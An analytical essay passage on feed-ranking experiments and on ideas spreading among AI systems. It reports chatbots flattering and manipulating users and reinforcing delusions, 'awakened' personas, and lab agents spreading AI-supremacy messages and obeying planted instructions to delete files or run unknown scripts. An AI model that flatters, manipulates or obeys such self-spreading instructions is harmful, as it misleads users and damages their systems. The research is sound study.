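In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested five rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X from September 2024 to February 2025. They randomly assigned 9,386 people to one of the rankings or to a control group with ordinary feeds. Two rankings promoted posts with language that might bring people together, such as signs of compassion, curiosity and reasoning, and one of these also demoted insults and outrage. Another replaced political posts with ones that challenged stereotypes, such as a conservative praising a Democrat. A fourth used a language model to find political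 posts that both an average Republican and an average Democrat would value. The fifth added news from 95 reliable outlets with varied political leanings.

The table shows the effects compared with ordinary feeds. Polarisation and experience are in standard deviations, and time is in minutes a day. An asterisk marks results that would occur less than 5 per cent of the time if the ranking had no effect.

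| Ranking | Polarisation | Reported experience | Time on X | Time on Facebook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promote bridging language | −0.015 | −0.025 | +0.15 | −0.30 |
| Promote bridging language, demote toxic posts | −0.042* | −0.016 | +0.48* | −0.37* |
| Challenge stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | +0.36* | −0.46* |
| Posts both parties might value | −0.011 | −0.010 | −0.51* | +0.06 |
| Add news | −0.044* | −0.068* | +0.19 | −0.38* |
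| All five together | −0.027* | −0.038* | +0.32* | −0.37* |

An effect of 0.027 standard deviations would move an average person from the 50th percentile of polarisation to about the 49th. The gap between people's feelings about the two parties, typically about 40 degrees on the 100-degree scale, narrowed by 1.5 degrees. People also became slightly more trusting of others in general. Their well-being, empathy for the other side, support for political violence and knowledge of the news didn't change measurably, even when the ranking added news.

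The reduction in polarisation is not firmly established. Stray and colleagues planned to examine ten main outcomes, and at least one of ten would often pass the 5 per cent significance test by chance. All five rankings moved polarisation in the same direction, which is reassuring, but they were all compared with the same control group, so an unusual control group would have shifted all five results the same way.

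The ranking based on what both parties might value, which comes closest to the baking example, had the smallest effect on polarisation. This is only weak evidence against bridging, because the ranking relied on a language model's predictions of what average Republicans and Democrats would value, and nobody systematically checked those predictions against real people's reactions.

People's reported experiences became slightly worse. They were asked whether they had recently learned something useful, made a meaningful connection, come across something that affected them badly or seen something they considered bad for the world. Adding news and challenging stereotypes had the worst effect, perhaps because news can be upsetting and people dislike having their expectations contradicted. A feed that makes people less hostile to each other can therefore be less pleasant to use, and a platform that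 judged it only by users' reported experiences might reject it.

Changing a feed in this way doesn't always reduce engagement. Time on Reddit fell by 0.2 minutes a day and time on Facebook by 0.37, but time on X rose by 0.32. The size of that rise is doubtful, because the five rankings' separate effects on X average about 0.13 minutes, and the combined figure of 0.32 is the same as the one Stray and colleagues give for the two rankings based on bridging language alone.

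### Why individual experiments find so little

The experiments differed greatly in how long they lasted and what they changed.

| Experiment | Platform | Length | Change to the feed | Political attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Facebook, Instagram | 3 months | Newest-first instead of ranked | No change found |
| Nyhan and colleagues | Facebook | 3 months | A third less from like-minded sources | No change found |
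| Gauthier and colleagues | X | 7 weeks | Algorithm on or off | More conservative when on, no change when off |
| Liu and colleagues | Copy of YouTube | 15–30 minutes | More one-sided or more extreme videos | Little or no change |
| Piccardi and colleagues | X, desktop only | 7 days | Hostile posts demoted or added | About 2 degrees warmer or colder |
| Stray and colleagues | Facebook, Reddit, X, desktop only | Up to 6 months | Five new rankings | Slightly less polarised |

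The simplest reading is that feeds have only small effects on political attitudes. People also hear about politics from television, friends and family, and most of what they see on Facebook isn't political. Nyhan and colleagues add that persuading people is generally hard, particularly during a heated election. Stanford GSB quotes the view that social media's role in polarisation is "potentially overstated".

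The effects also don't seem to build up much over time. Demoting hostile posts for a week made people about 2 degrees warmer towards the other party, while months of new rankings narrowed the gap between the parties by only 1.5 degrees. If the effects built up steadily, the longer experiment should have produced a much bigger change.

That comparison isn't entirely fair, because the longer experiment changed only a small part of what people saw. Its participants used the three platforms on their computers for an average of 8.5 minutes a day. The extension couldn't change what they saw on their phones, where most people use social media. People in the shorter experiment had X open for an average of 44 minutes a day, and the researchers had asked them to use it only on a computer.

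The other reading is that experiments like these miss effects on whole populations. They change the feeds of people scattered across a country, while nearly all of those people's friends keep the old ranking. The experiments also miss changes in what creators produce, as Clementson pointed out.

A small calculation with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. Suppose a new ranking makes a person 1.5 degrees warmer towards the other party. Suppose people also pick up a share m of the average change among those around them. If only one person gets the new ranking, that person changes by 1.5 degrees. If everybody gets it, the change x has to satisfy x = 1.5 + mx, so

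x = 1.5 / (1 − m).

If m is zero, the effect measured on individuals equals the effect on the population. If m is 0.5, the population effect is 3 degrees, and if m is 0.8, it is 7.5 degrees. In the experiment that hid toxic posts on Facebook and Twitter, people who saw fewer toxic posts also wrote fewer, which is some reason to expect m to be positive.

But m could also be negative. Once a ranking applies to everyone, political campaigns have a strong reason to learn to get around it, and they might do so by writing attacks in the compassionate language it rewards. Stray and colleagues expect the effects on friends and creators to make the benefits larger, which is plausible, but their experiment couldn't test it.

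Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello (2026) try to estimate population effects in *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*, using a model of the Italian debate on Twitter from 2018 to 2022. The model first predicts which politicians' and news outlets' posts each user sees, then which ones the user retweets. The researchers fitted it to real retweets and simulated giving newest-first feeds to a growing share of users. When everyone had one, users spread their attention over more sources, and the audiences of different sources overlapped more, in every month simulated. The number of retweets fell modestly.

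The simulation suggests that changing a feed can reorganise a debate even if surveys of individuals find no change in their opinions. But it measures who retweets whom, not what people believe, so it doesn't contradict the results from Facebook. It also treats the posts of politicians and news outlets as fixed, and assumes that users never retweet a source they didn't retweet the month before. It therefore can't capture creators changing what they write or people discovering new accounts, which are two of the most important possible effects.

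### An experiment that could decide

Experiments on whole communities are needed to detect changes in what people produce, and they could also test the two readings. Researchers would choose many towns or campuses where people mostly follow one another, and randomly decide what share of each community gets a new ranking. That share might be nobody, a tenth of users, or everyone.

If feeds affect only the people who read them, someone with the new ranking should change by the same amount whether few or all of the others in their town have it, and people who keep the old ranking should not change. If effects also spread through friends and creators, people with the new ranking should change more, or perhaps less, as more of their town gets it, and some of those who keep the old ranking should change too.

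Such an experiment should last at least a year, include phones, and start some people on the new ranking when they first open an account. Gauthier and colleagues found effects only when people switched the algorithm on, so new users may change most. Running the experiment without a platform's help would be hard. Stray and colleagues had to contact more than 250,000 people and spend over $400,000 on recruitment to get their 9,386 participants, who were scattered across the country. A platform could do it much more cheaply by introducing its next ranking in some places a year before others, if it chose the places at random and let outside researchers survey the people there.

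The surveys should also cover more than politics. None of these experiments measured changes in what people enjoyed, what they admired or how they hoped to spend their time. A feed might leave someone's opinion of both parties unchanged and still, over a few years, lead them to give up a hobby such as baking.

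## What happens when AI systems also write, select and pass on ideas

In the experiments on feeds, people wrote the posts and software rearranged them. AI systems now also write posts, recommend them and repeat them to other AI systems, so some ideas may spread with less help from people. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that this could weaken a long-standing protection that people hardly notice.

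### The argument step by step

The argument about culture runs as follows:

1. Cultural variants can spread whether they benefit people or exploit them.
2. All of them have needed human hosts. Printing presses, cameras and web analytics changed how ideas travel, but people still had to produce, choose and pass on the ideas.
3. This need has helped useful ideas and limited the damage from harmful ones, which tended to disappear when the communities they weakened lost out to others.
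4. AI is the first technology that could take over producing, choosing and transmitting ideas.
5. If it does, the limit in step 3 may weaken or disappear.

Step 3 is slightly stronger than the history supports. Competition between groups is slow, and the Xhosa prophecy ended mainly because its believers gave it up. But the argument still holds, because this kind of reconsideration also depends on human hosts. Unlike the Xhosa, an AI system that repeats a prophecy doesn't go hungry, so it would need some other reason to stop.

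Step 4 requires people to hand the work over to AI systems, which could happen without anyone deciding that machines should run culture. Kulveit and colleagues give several reasons why people might do so. AI systems can offer patience and affection that other people have no time to give, and can cheaply make songs and stories for a single listener. As more conversation passes through AI, people who avoid it will miss more. Societies also take years to recognise new dangers, as they did with spam.

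But someone who asks an AI system for a song and plays it to friends is still choosing the song and passing it on. The limit disappears only where people no longer write, select or pass on ideas, or do so little of this that their welfare hardly affects the result. In the milder future that Kulveit and colleagues describe, human culture flourishes but loses influence. They compare this to the situation of many Indigenous peoples in North America, who have better means than ever of making and sharing traditional art but are marginal in the states around them. In the worse future, AI systems make culture mostly for each other, and people can neither follow it nor benefit from it.

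### Different winners and faster change

AI could change which ideas succeed, and could also speed up the competition among them. Kulveit and colleagues treat these as separate risks because either could happen without the other.

If AI systems choose recipes for people, the recipes that spread may be those that a model can easily find, process and repeat, even if others taste better. Cooks may then write for AI systems, much as they now write for ranking algorithms. AI selection could therefore change which recipes succeed even if new ones appear no faster than before.

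Suppose human taste still decides everything, but software can try ten thousand versions of a cake video in an afternoon and keep the one that holds people's attention longest. Attention is only a rough measure of quality, so by Goodhart's law, testing more versions may not give people better videos.

Faster spread also gives people less time to develop resistance. Suppose that people need ten weeks to learn to recognise a new kind of false promise. If the number of hosts doubles every fortnight, it grows 32-fold in those ten weeks. If it doubled every day and the promise never ran out of new hosts, a single host would become more than eight billion in 33 days. Quicker warnings or a delay before release would help with this problem, but they would help much less with recipes that succeed because they are easy for machines to repeat.

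### When an idea no longer needs people

In *Why You Don't Believe in Xhosa Prophecies*, Kulveit uses Black Forest cake to show how human hosts limit ideas. No recipe for the cake is millions of words long, because people couldn't remember it. None uses the mathematics of quantum field theory, because people couldn't understand it, and none kills the cook, who couldn't then pass it on.

Kulveit then compares harmful ideas to germs that jump between species. A germ that kills its hosts too quickly may spread less, but this protects only the species that the germ depends on. If a virus lives mainly in one species and occasionally infects another, it can keep spreading in the first no matter how deadly it is to the second. People could be the occasional hosts of ideas that live mainly among AI systems.

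The comparison holds only if an idea can sustain itself among AI systems alone. Suppose that each AI system holding an idea passes it to *a* other AI systems and to *h* people, and that each of those people passes it to *k* AI systems but to no other people. The idea spreads if

a + hk > 1.

The numbers in the table are invented.

| Idea | a | h | k | a + hk | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs people and does them little harm | 0.5 | 2 | 0.4 | 1.3 | Spreads |
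| Needs people but harms them, so they pass it on less | 0.5 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.9 | Dies out |
| Spreads among AI systems alone and ruins people | 1.1 | 2 | 0 | 1.1 | Spreads |

As long as *a* is below 1, harm to people can still stop the idea. Above 1, it can't.

AI systems that write, select and pass on ideas still need electricity and chips, and people run the power stations and factories that supply them. An idea that killed everyone would soon lose its AI hosts too. But this dependence does little to protect any particular person or town, and it would shrink if machines took over that work.

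Kulveit thinks mass self-destruction is a less likely danger than ideas that lead people to pour resources into spreading those ideas through AI. Such an idea still depends on people, because supporters who go bankrupt have nothing more to give. The species-jump argument therefore fits this case less well than it fits mass self-destruction.

Raymond Douglas, who also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*, applies this reasoning to different routes of transmission in *Persona Parasitology*. An idea that spreads through a long private relationship between a user and a chatbot should be fairly mild, because it spreads only if the user keeps coming back. An idea that spreads through public posts can do more harm, since the user has to cope only long enough to post. If an idea spreads through text that future models learn from, what happens to the user after the upload doesn't affect its spread.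 When ideas spread between AI systems, nothing selects against harm to people.

Douglas admits that it is unclear whether this last route would lead to harm. One reason to suspect it would is that many of the worst human pandemics came from animals. But these pandemics are a biased sample, because most animal germs never make anyone ill and few people have heard of them.

### Indifference, control and the law

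One reader of Kulveit's essay objected that its argument leads to an absurd conclusion. Most of the world's ideas don't need Xhosa hosts, so by that reasoning they should have evolved to be as bad as possible for the Xhosa. Another reader asked why ideas that don't need people would be hostile to them rather than indifferent.

The second reader is right that selection makes harm to people more common only if the harm gets an idea copied more, or comes along with something that does. But an idea can also do serious harm that doesn't help it spread. The colonists' ideas about land could spread without the Xhosa, and the colony took most of the Xhosa's land while they were starving. Likewise, an idea that gets AI systems to use more electricity could raise people's bills even if hurting people doesn't help the idea spread.

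People also control AI systems in a way they never controlled germs. Douglas lists this among the ways the comparison with parasites could fail, because companies decide how to train their models and what the models may do. *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, another essay by Kulveit, notes that companies want assistants to seem harmless and often tell them to deny being conscious. That makes it harder for AI characters to win followers by claiming to suffer. Company control is a strong reply to the parasite comparison as long as companies know what they are selecting for and their customers want something good. A company that selects for repeat visits may get models with habits it never intended.

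A reader in Belgium doubted that people would lose influence while courts, property and elections still worked. The reader argued that even if people's labour became worthless, they could live on savings and welfare payments, the police would protect their property, and voters would remove a government that failed to protect them. Kulveit replied that none of this helps people whose preferences have changed, since the Xhosa would have voted to kill the cattle. He said people might freely agree, for example, to leave their wealth to AI successors or to plug themselves into machines that keep them blissful.

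The reader then granted that people might use their resources badly, but saw this as a matter of degree rather than a special catastrophe. Bad use of resources and catastrophe are closer than they seem. Laws against theft and violence would still prevent a great deal of harm, but they would not stop people from giving their resources away because they had learned to want to.

### Explaining a belief by how it spreads

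In the same essay, Kulveit explains why successionism, the view that AI should replace humanity, might spread. People who build AI know the arguments that it is dangerous, yet want to think of themselves as good. The thought of becoming obsolete is sad, the thought of extinction is dreadful, and technology has usually made life better. Successionism relieves all this discomfort by letting people see the builders as heroes and humanity's replacement as progress. It can also build on ideas that are already popular, such as that people are cruel or that AI systems are our children.

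This explanation is not meant to address whether successionism is true, and a similar one could be given for almost any belief. Fear of AI, for example, casts people who give warnings as heroes, makes their research seem very important, and spreads easily because alarming stories do. None of this is evidence about whether AI is dangerous. Kulveit's own account is also a meme, and it gives people who accept it a flattering reason not to listen to their opponents.

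If a view would have spread just as well whether it was true or false, its popularity isn't evidence for it, and a memetic explanation can show this. But the explanation doesn't change how good the arguments for the view are, so critics still have to answer them. Kulveit, who thinks successionism is false and dangerous, gives separate arguments against it in an appendix, including that most people want their children to inherit the future and that nobody could reverse a decision to let AI replace humanity.

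One reader responded to the essay by drafting slogans against successionism, but felt bad about it after recalling that the researcher Richard Ngo saw this kind of writing as escalating "memetic warfare" between people worried about AI and people who want to speed it up.

### Glue on pizza and Sydney

In May 2024, Google's AI suggested adding glue to pizza sauce to stop the cheese from sliding off. It had taken the idea from an eleven-year-old joke on Reddit. A journalist tried the recipe and wrote about it, and AI systems soon cited the article when recommending an eighth of a cup of glue. Kulveit presents this as an early, harmless case of a recipe human cooks would never have settled on.

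A joker, a journalist and several AI systems each passed the recipe on, and there is no sign that it hurt anybody. The people who repeated it mostly did so because it was ridiculous, whereas the AI systems repeated it as advice. They couldn't taste the result or recognize that the original was a joke. The loop still needed people, though, and a system that cites an article may have looked it up without learning from it in training.

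The joke's age fits a difference that Solé, Seoane and colleagues (2026), in *Cognition spaces*, build into a model of ideas spreading among people and language models. Each group's exposure to an idea, E, follows

dE/dt = α(Nx − E),

where x is the idea's share of everything in circulation, N is how much people and models are producing, and α is how fast the group forgets. Solé and colleagues assume that people forget faster than models do. Suppose that α is 1 a year for people and 0.1 for models, and that an idea suddenly drops out of circulation. Two years later, people's exposure has fallen to 14 per cent of what it was, and the models' only to 82 per cent. A model could then revive an idea that nearly everyone had forgotten. This is only an outline, which Solé and colleagues haven't tested against data.

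"Sydney" was a character that appeared in Microsoft's Bing Chat in early 2023. It was moody and defensive, and sometimes manipulative or hostile. Users shared their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and those texts entered the training data of later models. According to *Gradual Disempowerment*, a few lines of prompting are enough to make other companies' models, such as Llama 3.1 405B, behave like Sydney.

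The AI company Anthropic describes a language model as an actor or author that has learned to simulate many of the real and fictional people in its training data. A model trained on enough text about Sydney can therefore play Sydney, just as it can play Hamlet. This makes the loop plausible but weakens the evidence for it, because a character can be easy to summon without spreading. Users or journalists did nearly all of the copying. Kulveit and colleagues call the actual harm small, and companies now usually adjust their models to keep such characters from appearing.

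### The spiral personas

In 2025 some users began to copy AI characters on purpose. For *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Lopez (2025) searched hundreds of Reddit accounts, perhaps more, and found users who believed they had "awakened" a character in a chatbot, usually ChatGPT running GPT-4o. The characters claimed to be self-aware and wrote at length about spirals, recursion and consciousness. Lopez found almost no such cases before January 2025 and a sudden rise around the start of April.

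Users posted the characters' manifestos, pasted messages between AIs, and shared short prompts meant to bring out similar characters elsewhere. Lopez tried a few of these prompts, and about half worked, even on the newer ChatGPT 5. Some users also shared records that let others restore a specific character. One user joked, "We are being used as copy and paste bots." According to CivAI's *Parasitic AI*, the characters began to direct projects of this kind in about 30 per cent of cases.

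Lopez thinks most of the characters were parasitic because they encouraged false beliefs, including an inflated sense of the user's importance. Most users did not become psychotic, and the effects ranged from preventing suicide to causing it. Drug use, mental illness, brain injury and an interest in mysticism seemed to make people more susceptible. Lopez had recorded 115 cases and guessed that the total was between about 2,000 and tens of thousands. These figures can't show how often the characters did harm, because Lopez found people through their posts, which left out users who didn't post, and did not compare them with similar people who never encountered such a character.

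One reader compared this approach to describing Christianity as a strange text that makes people build churches, without mentioning what Christians believe. The reader argued that if users post messages because they think a suffering mind has asked them for help, misguided kindness explains their behavior without a parasite. Another reader liked the approach because the same claims would spread whether or not the characters were conscious. The first replied that nobody can predict which texts will spread without knowing why people choose to spread them.

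The first reader's explanation seems right and is close to Millikan's point. But explaining the behavior by kindness doesn't settle whether anyone was harmed. Lopez answers that an infected ant would still have a parasite even if it felt happy and eager to share its new feeling.

Douglas adds that the pattern of text is what gets copied, and that the character is more like a symptom. A kind and sincere character can therefore be part of a pattern that harms people, so these traits are poor evidence that the pattern is safe.

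It is also unclear how much copying there was. Many users were upset to find insights they had thought were private in other people's posts, which Lopez takes as a sign that the themes mostly arose independently. If so, the same model was producing similar characters for many people, much as Sperber thinks different minds rebuild similar ideas. The craze cooled in August 2025, probably because OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o on 7 August, though a user campaign soon brought it back. The decline also suggests that the themes came mostly from that model rather than from copying, because a pattern that had spread well among AI systems in general shouldn't have depended so much on one of them.

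Douglas predicted that within about a year the characters would split into distinct types, each suited to one route. Douglas also said that if they still looked much the same in late 2026, this would count against the comparison with parasites.

### Chains of language models

*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ideas can pass between AI agents, which are language models that use tools and act over many steps. In one set-up, six agents worked on a programming project, including one that was there to spread an idea. In the other, agents met in pairs, talked briefly and then forgot the conversation except for what they had written in their files. Each newly persuaded agent went on to meet others, for up to ten steps. The researchers improved the messages by repeatedly altering them and keeping the versions that spread best.

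Both harmless ideas, such as a love of whales, and harmful ones, such as the supremacy of AI over people, could spread, but their content often changed as they did. For example, a message about American dominance turned into one about the hardware and operating system that the agents ran on, and kept spreading without the original idea. The content changed less when agents copied messages word for word.

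If a host persuades a share p of the agents it meets, the idea spreads when each host meets more than 1/p others. Hosts of the most successful messages telling agents to carry out some action persuaded about half of the agents they met, so each host needed to meet only a little over two. In the terms of the species-jump example, *a* can therefore exceed 1, at least in a laboratory where all the agents are idle and run the same model.

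Harmful ideas generally did worse. In the programming team, AI supremacy took hold among agents running Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5, but not Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. More capable models weren't always safer, since GPT-5.4 was about as easy to persuade as Haiku 4.5 when the message called for an action. (The research came out of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.)

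A short warning about self-spreading ideas almost completely stopped them from spreading among AI agents, even when the researchers tried to develop messages that could overcome the warning. Warned agents sometimes talked other agents out of the idea. Agents with work to do often got distracted and forgot to pass it on.

The experiments harmed nobody, because the agents worked in closed test environments. In the programming team, agents converted to AI supremacy rarely did anything truly harmful. But when agents met in pairs, some of the messages that reliably spread contained instructions to delete files from a user's home directory or run an install script from an unknown source, and agents carried them out. When messages had to compete with unrelated posts on an imitation social feed, the method failed unless it was combined with a conventional computer virus.

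The successful messages tended to use the same themes of consciousness, persistence, resonance and science fiction, mostly regardless of the idea they carried. This resembles the spiral personas and suggests that language models pull ideas towards certain forms. But a language model also wrote the variations, and its training data may have included descriptions of the spiral personas.

### A social network for AI agents

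Moltbook, a forum that opened to AI agents in January 2026, seemed to show ideas spreading among them in public. Within days, agents had apparently founded a religion about crustaceans and declared humanity obsolete. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) traced six of these viral episodes to their origins and found that none had clearly begun with an agent acting alone.

Agents on the forum normally ran at regular intervals, so Li treated irregular posting as a sign that a person was involved. Four of the six sensations started with accounts that looked human-influenced, one followed the platform's suggestions, and one was unclear. Of the accounts with enough posts to judge, 15.3 per cent looked autonomous. Timing is indirect evidence, since a technical fault can also make an agent post irregularly.

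The agents behaved in some ways like people on social media. *MoltNet* (2026), which followed 148,000 of them for a month, found that they posted more after getting many upvotes, drifted from the personalities their owners had described, and objected when others broke a community's norms. An audience of AI systems may therefore influence what AI systems write. But *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) found shallow conversations full of stock phrases, and its author couldn't verify that AI agents had written everything.

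Papadopoulos and colleagues also searched Moltbook for ideas that included instructions for agents to pass them on. They found several attempts, but none spread very successfully. So far, the condition for a species jump has been met in a laboratory but apparently not on the largest public forum where anyone has looked for it.

### Flattery

Flattery can spread without AI systems talking to each other. If users approve of answers that praise them, and a company trains its model on that approval, the model will praise people more. When the company releases the model, the habit spreads to millions of conversations. People still do all the choosing, so this is a different problem from ideas that can spread without people.

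The best-known case is the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI released in April 2025. According to *the alignment problem is upstream of the model*, a second-hand account written partly with AI, the safety team warned that the model flattered users too much, but OpenAI released it anyway because users who tested it came back more often. Solé and colleagues cite documented cases in which GPT-4o flattered users, manipulated them or reinforced their delusions as an example of memes "no longer tightly aligned with human interests". The cases show that some people were harmed, but not how many, or how much of the harm came from flattery.

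A reader of Douglas's essay suggested that training for approval could easily teach a model to answer in vaguely spiritual language when a conversation was already heading that way. Steering susceptible users towards such conversations would be harder to learn. Changing people over several months so that they became susceptible would be harder still, because the company would have to reward the model for what users did long afterwards. The reader thought this was still years away. The same problem of planning over long periods arises with recommender systems.

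### Memetic capture

In *Memetic Capture*, Sahoo (2026) proposes a way to notice if people are losing influence over culture. Memetic capture happens when AI agents gradually take over how communities produce, choose, pass on and argue about ideas, until culture no longer mainly serves people and they can no longer tell that it doesn't. Sahoo thinks this makes culture more dangerous than the economy, because people notice when they lose their jobs but may not notice that their values have changed.

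Sahoo's Cultural Human Influence Index is a weighted average of four numbers between 0 and 1:

- **Production** is 1 minus the share of people's attention that goes to AI-made works.
- **Selection** is the share of decisions about what to show people that have meaningful human oversight, with larger channels counting for more.
- **Participation** is the time people spend socially with other people, divided by their total social time with people and AI.
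- **Diversity** compares the variety of languages, styles and values in AI-made culture with that in human-made culture, and can't go above 1.

Citizens' assemblies, with members drawn by lot, would set the weights. The numbers below are invented, and all four parts count equally.

| Part of the index | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Production | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Selection | 0.20 | 0.40 |
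| Participation | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Diversity | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Index | 0.65 | 0.65 |

The index stays the same even though people now spend three times as much of their social time with AI. Sahoo guards against this by requiring a review whenever any one part falls too far within a year. Sahoo acknowledges that the diversity score has a related weakness, because AI-made culture would look more diverse by comparison if human culture became more uniform.

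A larger difficulty is that the index measures influence rather than benefit. Trier in 1590 would have scored almost perfectly, because people wrote the treatises on witches, chose which ones to print and talked only to other people. A good AI tutor would lower the score even if its pupils flourished. Sahoo accepts that a community might knowingly choose more AI in its culture, but sees no satisfactory way to reconcile that choice with a falling index.

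The definition also makes capture hard to disprove, because people who say they are happy with the new culture might have failed to notice the capture. As with successionism, someone could use the definition to dismiss any taste they disliked. Measuring the four parts separately is more useful than asking whether a society has been captured, because people can check the measurements.

None of the index's four parts measures how often AI systems pass ideas to each other without a person involved. The species-jump argument depends on that number, and the companies that run the agents could record it more easily than most of what the index includes.
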